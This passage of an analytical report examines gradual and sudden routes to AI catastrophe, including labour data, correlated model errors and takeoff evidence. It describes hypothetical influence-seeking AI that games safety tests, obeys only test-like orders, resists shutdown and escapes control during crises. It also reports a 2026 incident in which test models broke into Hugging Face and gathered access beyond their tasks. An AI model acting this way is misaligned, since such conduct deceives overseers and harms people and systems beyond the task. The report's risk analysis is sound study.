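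Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A firm can hire fewer people without shrinking if fewer people leave. If a company of 1,000 people used to hire 80 a year and lose 80, and now hires 50 and loses 50, it still employs 1,000. Its existing staff may notice no change, but 30 fewer newcomers get a job there each year.

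In Canada, by contrast, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, according to the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026). Mehdi and Frenette couldn't separate any effect of AI from the recovery after COVID-19, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that a later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring.

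The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms have adopted it only modestly and little time has passed.

Ordinary technological change explains most of this about as well as gradual drift does. New machines have often reduced demand for some workers, who then found other jobs. The two explanations differ more about what happens next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practice. If companies stop giving junior workers that practice, they could run short of people able to check the AI's work, as gradual drift predicts. If young people learn the same skills elsewhere, the change will look more like earlier technological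 changes.

### Are workers losing bargaining power?

A fall in hiring weakens the bargaining position of young applicants, but labour's share of income, the part that people receive for their work, is a better measure of how much the economy depends on workers in general. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If output grows to 120 and wages grow to 63, workers are better paid, but their share has fallen from 60% to 52.5%. Their taxes and their threat to strike would then probably matter less to governments and companies.

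Pay figures alone can't show whether people are losing influence to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had so far adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, and it doesn't measure how much of a company's income goes to its owners.

A falling labour share alone wouldn't confirm gradual drift. In the United States, it fell during the 2000s, long before chatbots, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. Better evidence would be a faster fall that began after AI spread and was largest in the industries that use AI most. If the share fell at first but recovered as people moved into new work, ordinary technological change would explain the fall better.

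### Can AI change people's minds without their noticing?

Experiments suggest that AI can influence what people write and do, and *Who's in Charge?* reviews several of them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, found that writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions in the finished texts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that talking to a flattering AI about a real conflict made people less willing to make up with the other person. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial in which people readily acted on the AI's advice but felt no lasting benefit.

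People can follow an AI's advice and still be able to decide for themselves, as they do with advice from doctors and friends. To test for gradual drift, researchers would need to track AI users for months or years and see whether their opinions kept moving towards the AI's, compared with the opinions of similar people who didn't use it.

Even a small effect could decide a close election if many voters used the same assistant. Suppose half of voters use it, and it moves 2% of those users from one party to the other. Then 1% of all voters switch, which changes the gap between the parties by 2 percentage points.

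When people know that AI is trying to persuade them, its influence fits ordinary technological change fairly well, since radio and television also gave their owners new ways to reach voters. People who change their minds after hearing a good argument can still decide for themselves. They would lose influence if a few companies or governments controlled the arguments that everyone heard, but they would lose it to those companies or governments, not to AI.

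### Are people resisting?

In a 2025 survey that DG Trésor cites, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

Some institutions have tried to keep AI out. The two largest American school districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York City in January 2023. New York dropped its ban that May.

Jedlička, who criticised gradual accounts for leaving out resistance, would expect this kind of reaction. It is also direct evidence that these districts could still reverse course and tell schools to stop. But they acted when teachers had barely begun to use AI, and they couldn't easily control what students used at home. New York's decision to drop its ban fits the worry that restrictions are hard to keep up, though the city may have decided that the ban was a mistake. A similar ban would be harder to carry out at a company that had already replaced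 its junior staff, or in a tax office whose officers had forgotten how to decide a case.

Opposition to AI can also grow alongside its use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers had adopted AI. A person may think AI is moving too fast and still use it at work because colleagues do.

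## How could widely deployed AI fail suddenly without a jump in capability?

AI could cause a sudden breakdown without becoming any more capable if many systems failed at once and people could no longer manage without them. In Christiano's account, the systems fail together because breaking away from human control has started to serve their goals. In a simpler version, systems without hidden goals fail together because they share a flaw.

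### How could influence-seeking systems come to run society?

Part II of *What failure looks like* starts with training, which tries many ways of behaving and keeps whatever scores well. Suppose a developer trains an AI to run warehouses and rewards it for on-time deliveries. If good results are the way to get control of more warehouses, an AI that aims for power will deliver on time, and the developer will see the same score as for an AI that aims only to run warehouses well.

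Testing for good conduct may not help much, because a system can pass by working out what the testers want. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 candidate systems, 10 of which are influence-seeking, and drops any that fail an annual test. Each year, about half of the well-meaning systems fail through honest mistakes, while the influence-seeking ones all pass. After five years, about 31 well-meaning systems and all 10 influence-seeking ones remain, so the influence-seeking share has risen from 1% to 24%.

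Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking AI to an immune system. He thinks these efforts work only while the overseers understand more than the systems they oversee. Once AI can outthink people, the overseers would have to be AI as well, and training could make them seek influence too.

For a long time, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice, so people would hand them more work. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or a police system might defend itself when officials tried to shut it down. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger but to find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce, so they may wait for a clear warning before acting. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one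 that would serve as that warning.

Meanwhile, as society becomes more dependent on AI, an influence-seeking system can expect to gain more by breaking away from human control. Suppose it keeps influence worth 10 if it behaves. If it breaks away, it gets 50 if people fail to regain control and nothing if they succeed. Behaving is the better choice as long as people have more than an 80% chance of regaining control. When that chance falls from 81% to 79%, breaking away becomes the better choice, even though society is barely more dependent than before.

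AI systems that broke away from human control would probably do so during a crisis. If people have a 90% chance of regaining control in a normal year but only 70% during a war, breaking away first becomes worthwhile during the war. A natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could have the same effect. The systems wouldn't need to coordinate, because one crisis would change the incentives for all of them.

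The failure would then spread as the damage from a few misbehaving systems put others in conditions unlike those in their training, causing them to fail too. Frightened people would make matters worse by no longer following the normal rules. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but Christiano expects the influence-seeking systems to remain after this one and to be too sophisticated for people to remove.

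### Could people lose control without any disaster?

Christiano also describes a bloodless version. As ministries, police forces and armies automate, their leaders come to rely on a complicated chain of machines to carry out orders.

Suppose a defence minister orders a fleet of automated ships back to port, but they don't move. She sends officers to take over the control centre, but their transport and radios run on the same systems as the ships, so they never arrive. She still legally commands the fleet, but her orders have no effect. Influence-seeking systems could also gain this kind of control legally or by deceiving people.

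In this version, people gradually lose control without noticing, then suddenly find out. Practice orders might reveal the problem while the minister could still replace the system, but an influence-seeking system would have good reason to obey any order that looked like a test.

### Could many systems fail together without hidden goals?

Widely deployed AI systems could fail suddenly if they shared a model. Suppose ten power companies each use AI to run their part of the grid, and a heatwave has a 5% chance of making any one system fail. If the systems fail independently, eight or more will fail together in about 1.6 out of a billion heatwaves. If all ten companies run the same model and it responds to the heatwave in the same way everywhere, all ten systems will fail together in 5% of heatwaves.

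The number of suppliers makes a large difference:

| Models in use | Chance that eight or more companies fail together |
|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 1.6 in a billion |
| Three independent models, used by four, three and three companies | 1 in 8,000 |
| Two independent models, used by five companies each | 1 in 400 |
| One model | 1 in 20 |

Each company's risk is 5% in every row, so a manager who checks only their own company's system sees no reason to avoid the most popular model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes this point about British finance, where a firm acting alone can neither see this shared dependency nor remove it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible source of risk to the whole financial system.

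The actual market is closest to the row with three models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have about 80% of the market, and a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on that model. Some dangers could affect several developers' models at once. The paper's examples include poisoned training data, malicious instructions that spread between AI agents, and flaws in the software standards that agents use to connect to other programs.

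Systems can also cause trouble together while each is working normally. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data may settle on the same strategy without their owners agreeing to it. If every bank's agent sells the same bonds on the same morning, the price collapses.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models a large group of agents built on one underlying model and finds that some of the risk remains however many agents are added. The connections between agents affect how far a failure spreads, but reducing the remaining risk requires preventing the fault in the shared model or no longer relying on that model.

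### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Models from different suppliers often make the same errors, so buying from several suppliers protects society less than the table suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern holds, the market could become less varied as models improve.

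The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the employers had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

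How often every system fails at once matters most for a sudden breakdown. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). This was about 2.5 times the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 problems.

How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time. All three might never fail together, or they might do so as often as a quarter of the time. A regulator that compared suppliers two at a time could therefore miss the risk that all their models fail at once.

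AI models also make similar errors when they forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Some correlation was inevitable, because an event nobody could foresee surprises every forecaster.

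Spiro found no clear sign that experienced human forecasters had adopted the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and less experienced people may rely on AI more.

Other evidence suggests that some models make very different errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between the errors of Claude and Google's Gemini was only 0.12, while it exceeded 0.85 for every pair among eight other models. A backup model could therefore help an institution a lot or hardly at all, depending on which model it chooses.

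Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we compare them with, and on which models and questions we choose. For example, if two models both fail a nearly impossible problem, that is only weak evidence that they share a flaw, while the same mistake on an easy problem would be stronger evidence.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested the common advice to pair models from different families. They studied how 15 models judged whether claims were true, partly by reading the models' internal activity. With one method, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another method, that share was higher across families than within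 them (8.9% versus 8.4%).

The benefit was small because shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then:

chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the ten power companies use two models, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both models fail 0.25% of the time. At a correlation of 0.26, both fail about 1.5% of the time, and at 0.36, about 2%. A second supplier would still help, since a single model would fail all ten companies at once 5% of the time, but it would help less than the companies might expect. Gorbett and colleagues measured judgments about claims, so their correlations are not estimates for power grids.

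Shared errors also weaken oversight, because a model that checks another may miss the same things. Kohli (2026), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that a panel of nine frontier-model judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If developers rely on such panels to spot influence-seeking, adding judges may not improve safety much.

A model's wrong answer does not cause a blackout by itself. Two companies might give the same model different permissions, or one might have an engineer approve every major action. These differences could limit correlated failure even in a market with a single supplier, as long as the engineer can still recognise a bad decision.

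### Why did society recover from earlier failures?

Two well-documented failures of automated systems spread very quickly, but people repaired most of the damage within hours or days. Neither involved AI like today's.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. It reports that major indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6%. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 down, and that regulators blamed a trading algorithm.

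Prices steadied after a five-second trading pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled the extreme trades after the market closed. Officials had agreed that day on a common standard for which trades to cancel.

In July 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, hospitals and other businesses around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was widespread because many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its failure could do.

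The repair was simple but slow. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that staff had to apply it by hand on each computer unless they could automate the job. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* reported within days that a significant number of the devices were working again.

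In 2010, traders still knew roughly what the shares were worth, and the exchanges could use their records to undo the worst trades. In 2024, engineers understood the fault, and more than 99% of Windows computers still worked, so they had the tools to repair the rest. The faulty software also didn't resist repair, whereas an influence-seeking system might. Recovery would be much harder if the people who understood the work had left, or if the repair tools relied on the model that had failed.

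### How could recovery become impossible without anyone noticing?

Skills and backups can decay for years while everything seems to work. Suppose AI runs a country's power grid, and engineers could at first restore power by hand within 24 hours of a failure. Hospitals have enough generator fuel for 72 hours. Experienced engineers retire and the others get less practice, so restoring power takes 15% longer each year. It would take 64 hours after seven years, which the hospitals could just get through, but 73 hours a year later, when their fuel would run out before power returned.

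Nobody would notice anything different on the day the country passed that limit. If a failure this serious has a 5% chance each year, there is a 66% chance that none happens in those eight years and nobody learns how slow the repair has become. If the AI is more reliable and the annual chance is only 1%, that rises to 92%. Making the system more reliable gives people less reason to practise and makes an untested loss of skill more likely.

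Backups can shrink too. If hospitals cut their fuel reserves by 5% a year to save money, the limit comes after six years instead of eight. Each cut looks reasonable when the generators have barely run since the previous cut.

A real crisis would be more confusing than this example. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (January 2025), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes how AI could go wrong without any clear single cause. In the power example, engineers might first have to work out whether the heatwave, a cyberattack or the AI itself caused the blackout. After five years of declining skills, a day's delay would be enough for even hospitals that kept their full reserves to run out of fuel.

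A yearly drill would reveal the problem. But the drill would require switching the AI off, which could cause a blackout if the engineers were badly out of practice. Officials might postpone the drill for that reason, and every year of delay would make it riskier.

This mechanism requires the loss of only one skill, so it can operate long before a society reaches Kasirzadeh's threshold, where the next shock causes a collapse. But it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a failure, its spread and the loss of any way to recover each need separate evidence. People live in many different places and can adapt, so enough of them may survive a terrible disaster to rebuild.

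In the power example, neighbouring countries could send engineers and fuel unless the same heatwave had disabled the same model on their own grids. To judge whether a breakdown could be permanent, researchers would need to know which countries and industries could still work without AI, and whether they could help the rest.

### What does the Hugging Face attack show?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack supports the idea that capable models can cause serious harm that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Christiano's account.

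Nolan reported that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that reviewed the attack, concluded that the models were seeking a high score, not following a longer-term scheme. Anthropic said that in its own incidents that summer, its Mythos 5 model was similarly willing to take harmful actions to finish an assigned task.

Unlike the patient system in Part II, a score-seeking system has no reason to behave well for years while waiting for a better opportunity, so it is more likely to misbehave early, when people can still respond. However, a patient system would avoid causing an incident like this one, so developers can't learn how many patient systems they have missed by reviewing the models they catch.

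Some of the models' behaviour came closer to influence-seeking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group. Agents also adopted one another's goals. This suggests that influence-seeking could grow out of an ordinary attempt to score well, and that copies of a model could go wrong together. But the agents coordinated badly and sometimes disrupted one another's work.

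The attack doesn't show what happens when society depends on AI, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. No hospital or bank relied on it, and OpenAI said the availability of its products was unaffected, so people could stop the tests without shutting down anything important. In a sudden breakdown of AI that society depends on, stopping the system would itself cause some of the harm.

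### How common would influence-seeking be?

Christiano wrote that he didn't know how likely training was to produce systems that seek influence. He was worried because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals matches what its developers intend. But training changes systems gradually, and an early system may not be clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Developers might therefore get a system that roughly does the right thing before it could benefit from seeking influence.

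Christiano didn't find this fully reassuring. If such a system still understood its goal imperfectly, training could improve its score either by correcting that understanding or by making the system slightly more influence-seeking. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less likely but possible that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

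The argument depends heavily on how good influence-seeking systems are at passing tests. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, they passed every time and their share rose to 24%. If they pass 60% of the time, compared with 50% for well-meaning systems, their share after five years is only about 2.5%. Influence-seeking systems also fail some tests by mistake, so the smaller advantage may be more realistic for today's models, but it could grow as models get better at recognising tests.

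The Hugging Face attack shows how training can encourage bad behaviour by accident, though it doesn't show how common influence-seeking is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some models had received rewards during training after they got around restrictions. Such rewards can strengthen the behaviour even if nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

### Do small failures lead to repairs?

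People sometimes respond quickly to a sudden failure. Within two weeks of the Flash Crash, American exchanges had proposed a five-minute trading pause for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. They had good reason to act because the crash was public, many investors had lost money, and a pause was easy to introduce.

OpenAI was slower to respond to early signs. Axios reported that an OpenAI team noticed models getting around restrictions in late May. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls only after the attack. It admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. This case suggests that companies may fix a problem only once it has hurt someone outside the company.

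When many institutions share a model, the supplier can fix a fault for all of them with one update, whereas separate systems would each need their own fix. But a bad update can also disrupt all of them at once, and the CrowdStrike outage began with an update. Sending each update to a few customers first would reduce that danger, though it would delay urgent repairs for everyone else.

Repairs can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous behaviors, and its developer's monitors can detect 90 of them. If the developer trains away everything the monitors find, reported incidents fall to zero, but 10 dangerous behaviors remain. Customers may then trust the model with more important work, so the next failure could be a large one with no smaller failure before it.

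## What does a fast takeoff require, and is AI progress speeding up that way?

A fast takeoff requires that AI do nearly all the research that improves AI, and that each improvement bring the next one sooner. By October 2026, AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. But the measurements so far fit a one-time speedup about as well as a pace that keeps rising.

### What are the steps in the argument?

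Irving Good originally argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He saw no sign in human evolution that gains become much harder near the human level, since our ancestors went from ape-like minds to inventing science with brains about four times as large. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, every gain in its intelligence increases that effort.

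The argument depends on five premises:

1. AI can do nearly all the research that improves AI, including choosing what to try.
2. Better AI supplies more research, because the same chips can run more copies or cleverer ones.
3. Improvements don't become harder to find faster than the research effort grows.
4. Limited computing power and slow experiments don't hold the work back.
5. The limits of the technology lie far above human ability.

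A fast takeoff becomes a catastrophe only if the resulting AI is misaligned or serves someone who abuses it, and nobody stops the process in time.

The best-known version of the story is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. In early 2026 these models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by September 2027 it makes about a year's worth of progress every week. Its staff then find evidence that the strongest model is misaligned, while a Chinese project is only months behind. In one ending OpenBrain keeps using the model, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the other it goes back to older models that people can monitor more easily.

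### When does each improvement bring the next one sooner?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in software, which could run on chips that a company already owns. Their research group, Forethought, explains in a piece that this loop accelerates progress only if good ideas don't run out too quickly.

In a simple model, software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and r is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce.

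At r = 2, efficiency doubles whenever cumulative effort grows by a factor of 1.41. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes only 71% as long. At r = 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for each doubling. Twice as many researchers then face four times as much work, and the doubling takes twice as long. In general:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

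If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15.5 years | About 510 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 71% as long | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

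At r = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many doublings take only 3.4 times as long as the first. In the model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite after about 20 months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall as researchers ran out of improvements.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for today's AI. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated r in 2024 from the history of several kinds of software, and got a figure below 1 for chess programs but above 1 for image recognition. Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that it starts above 1. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that software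 improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten.

Progress could become very fast even if it didn't keep accelerating. Handing all the research to AI might make research eight times as fast, for example by adding more researchers than any company could hire. The first doubling of AI's efficiency would then take about three weeks instead of six months. If each later doubling took just as long (r = 1), AI would become 32 times as efficient in under four months.

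### Could computing power hold the process back?

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. If 70% of a project is thinking and coding and 30% is waiting for experiments, AI that does the thinking and coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only 2.7 times as fast. Unless the experiments also become quicker, the project can never get more than 3.3 times as fast, however clever the AI becomes.

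Research might need less computing power, because more efficient software reduces the amount many experiments use and better researchers would run fewer pointless ones. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it a real possibility that some ideas work only in very large models, and that testing them would therefore still take a great deal of computing power. Algorithmic progress might then be much slower for a company that couldn't keep increasing the scale of its training.

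By the same arithmetic, a doubling in the pace of research doesn't show that an explosion will follow. In the example, AI doubles the pace once it makes the thinking and coding 3.5 times as fast. After that, the pace can rise only by another factor of about 1.7, however fast the thinking and coding become.

Davidson thinks the late-2026 evidence counts against the most extreme version of the objection, that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. But the evidence doesn't test his preferred version, that progress can speed up to at most several times today's pace.

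### Can AI do the research yet?

AI is already very good at experiments that somebody else has planned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and tries to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

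Claude-based agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and how to score it, but the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

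Judgement is harder. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. In 64% of cases, a separate Claude that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. The figure for the best model five months earlier was 51%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

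OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October, the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

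These percentages depend on which tasks people hand over. As staff come to trust the agents, they may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Or they may learn which tasks suit the agents and assign those, which would exaggerate the improvement. The premise that AI can do nearly all the research was still false in autumn 2026, though less obviously false than a year earlier.

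### What would acceleration look like?

AI progress can be exponential without accelerating, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A quantity that doubles every four months grows very fast, but its doubling time is constant. It accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. In a discontinuity, progress jumps at one point and may then return to its old pace.

The three are easy to confuse for a while. Many researchers track progress with an index that combines scores from many tests, and usually read a steady rise in it as exponential progress. Take an index that has been rising by 15 points a year and then gains 29 in a year:

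| What happened | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| The pace changed once and is now steady | 29 points | 29 points |
| The pace keeps accelerating | 29 points | 56 points |
| The index jumped 14 points and returned to its old pace | 29 points | 15 points |

The yearly totals differ only in the second year. Monthly scores could reveal a jump sooner, but only if developers finish models often enough and outsiders learn about the unreleased ones.

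A total can also grow at a rising rate when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total's growth sped up partly because Anthropic made up more of it. If a company with revenue of 10 grows 3.5-fold every year and a company with revenue of 1 grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

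A deeper problem is that nobody has a natural unit for AI ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. An extra point on an AI index may not always mean the same gain in ability, so a bend in the curve could come from the index's scale rather than a change in AI progress.

### Has progress at Anthropic really doubled in speed?

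METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

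METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals'.

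METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). They put this about five months ahead of AI 2027, the scenario published by their group, the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

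For overall progress to become 1.7 times as fast, staff productivity would have to rise by much more than 1.7 times, because progress also depends on computing power. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI increased their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In the earlier example, where 30% of a project is waiting, a fourfold gain in the other 70% would make the whole project 2.1 times as fast.

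Lines of code are a still weaker guide. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) gave several possible reasons in a July note. AI may write longer code to do the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Researchers may also produce code that adds nothing to their research because letting AI write it is fun.

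The public can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is among the redacted material. METR takes no payment for its work, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

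The data count against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Telling a new steady pace from continuing acceleration is harder. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming that AI's contribution was only 1.2 in May 2026. If it really rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, that would fit a strengthening feedback loop. But the 1.7 figure rests on METR's guess about AI's share, and an error in either figure could create a false trend or hide a real one.

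The report convinced Davidson that AI will fully automate its own research sooner than he had expected. He also now thinks an intelligence explosion is somewhat more likely, because AI had added more research labour than he would have predicted from its scores. But he writes that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could still go either way".

### What do the public measurements show?

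METR's other well-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and tested models on the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

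A constant doubling time of 3.6 months means fast but steady growth. The case for acceleration rests on earlier doubling times being longer. Anthropic's June article put them at about seven months at first and about four more recently. The drop from seven months to four is large, but the drop from four to 3.6 is small enough that the new, harder tasks METR added in November could explain it.

Individual models are a poor guide to the trend. Anthropic illustrated the acceleration with three of its own models, which could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Those figures imply that task length doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, so on their own they would show progress slowing.

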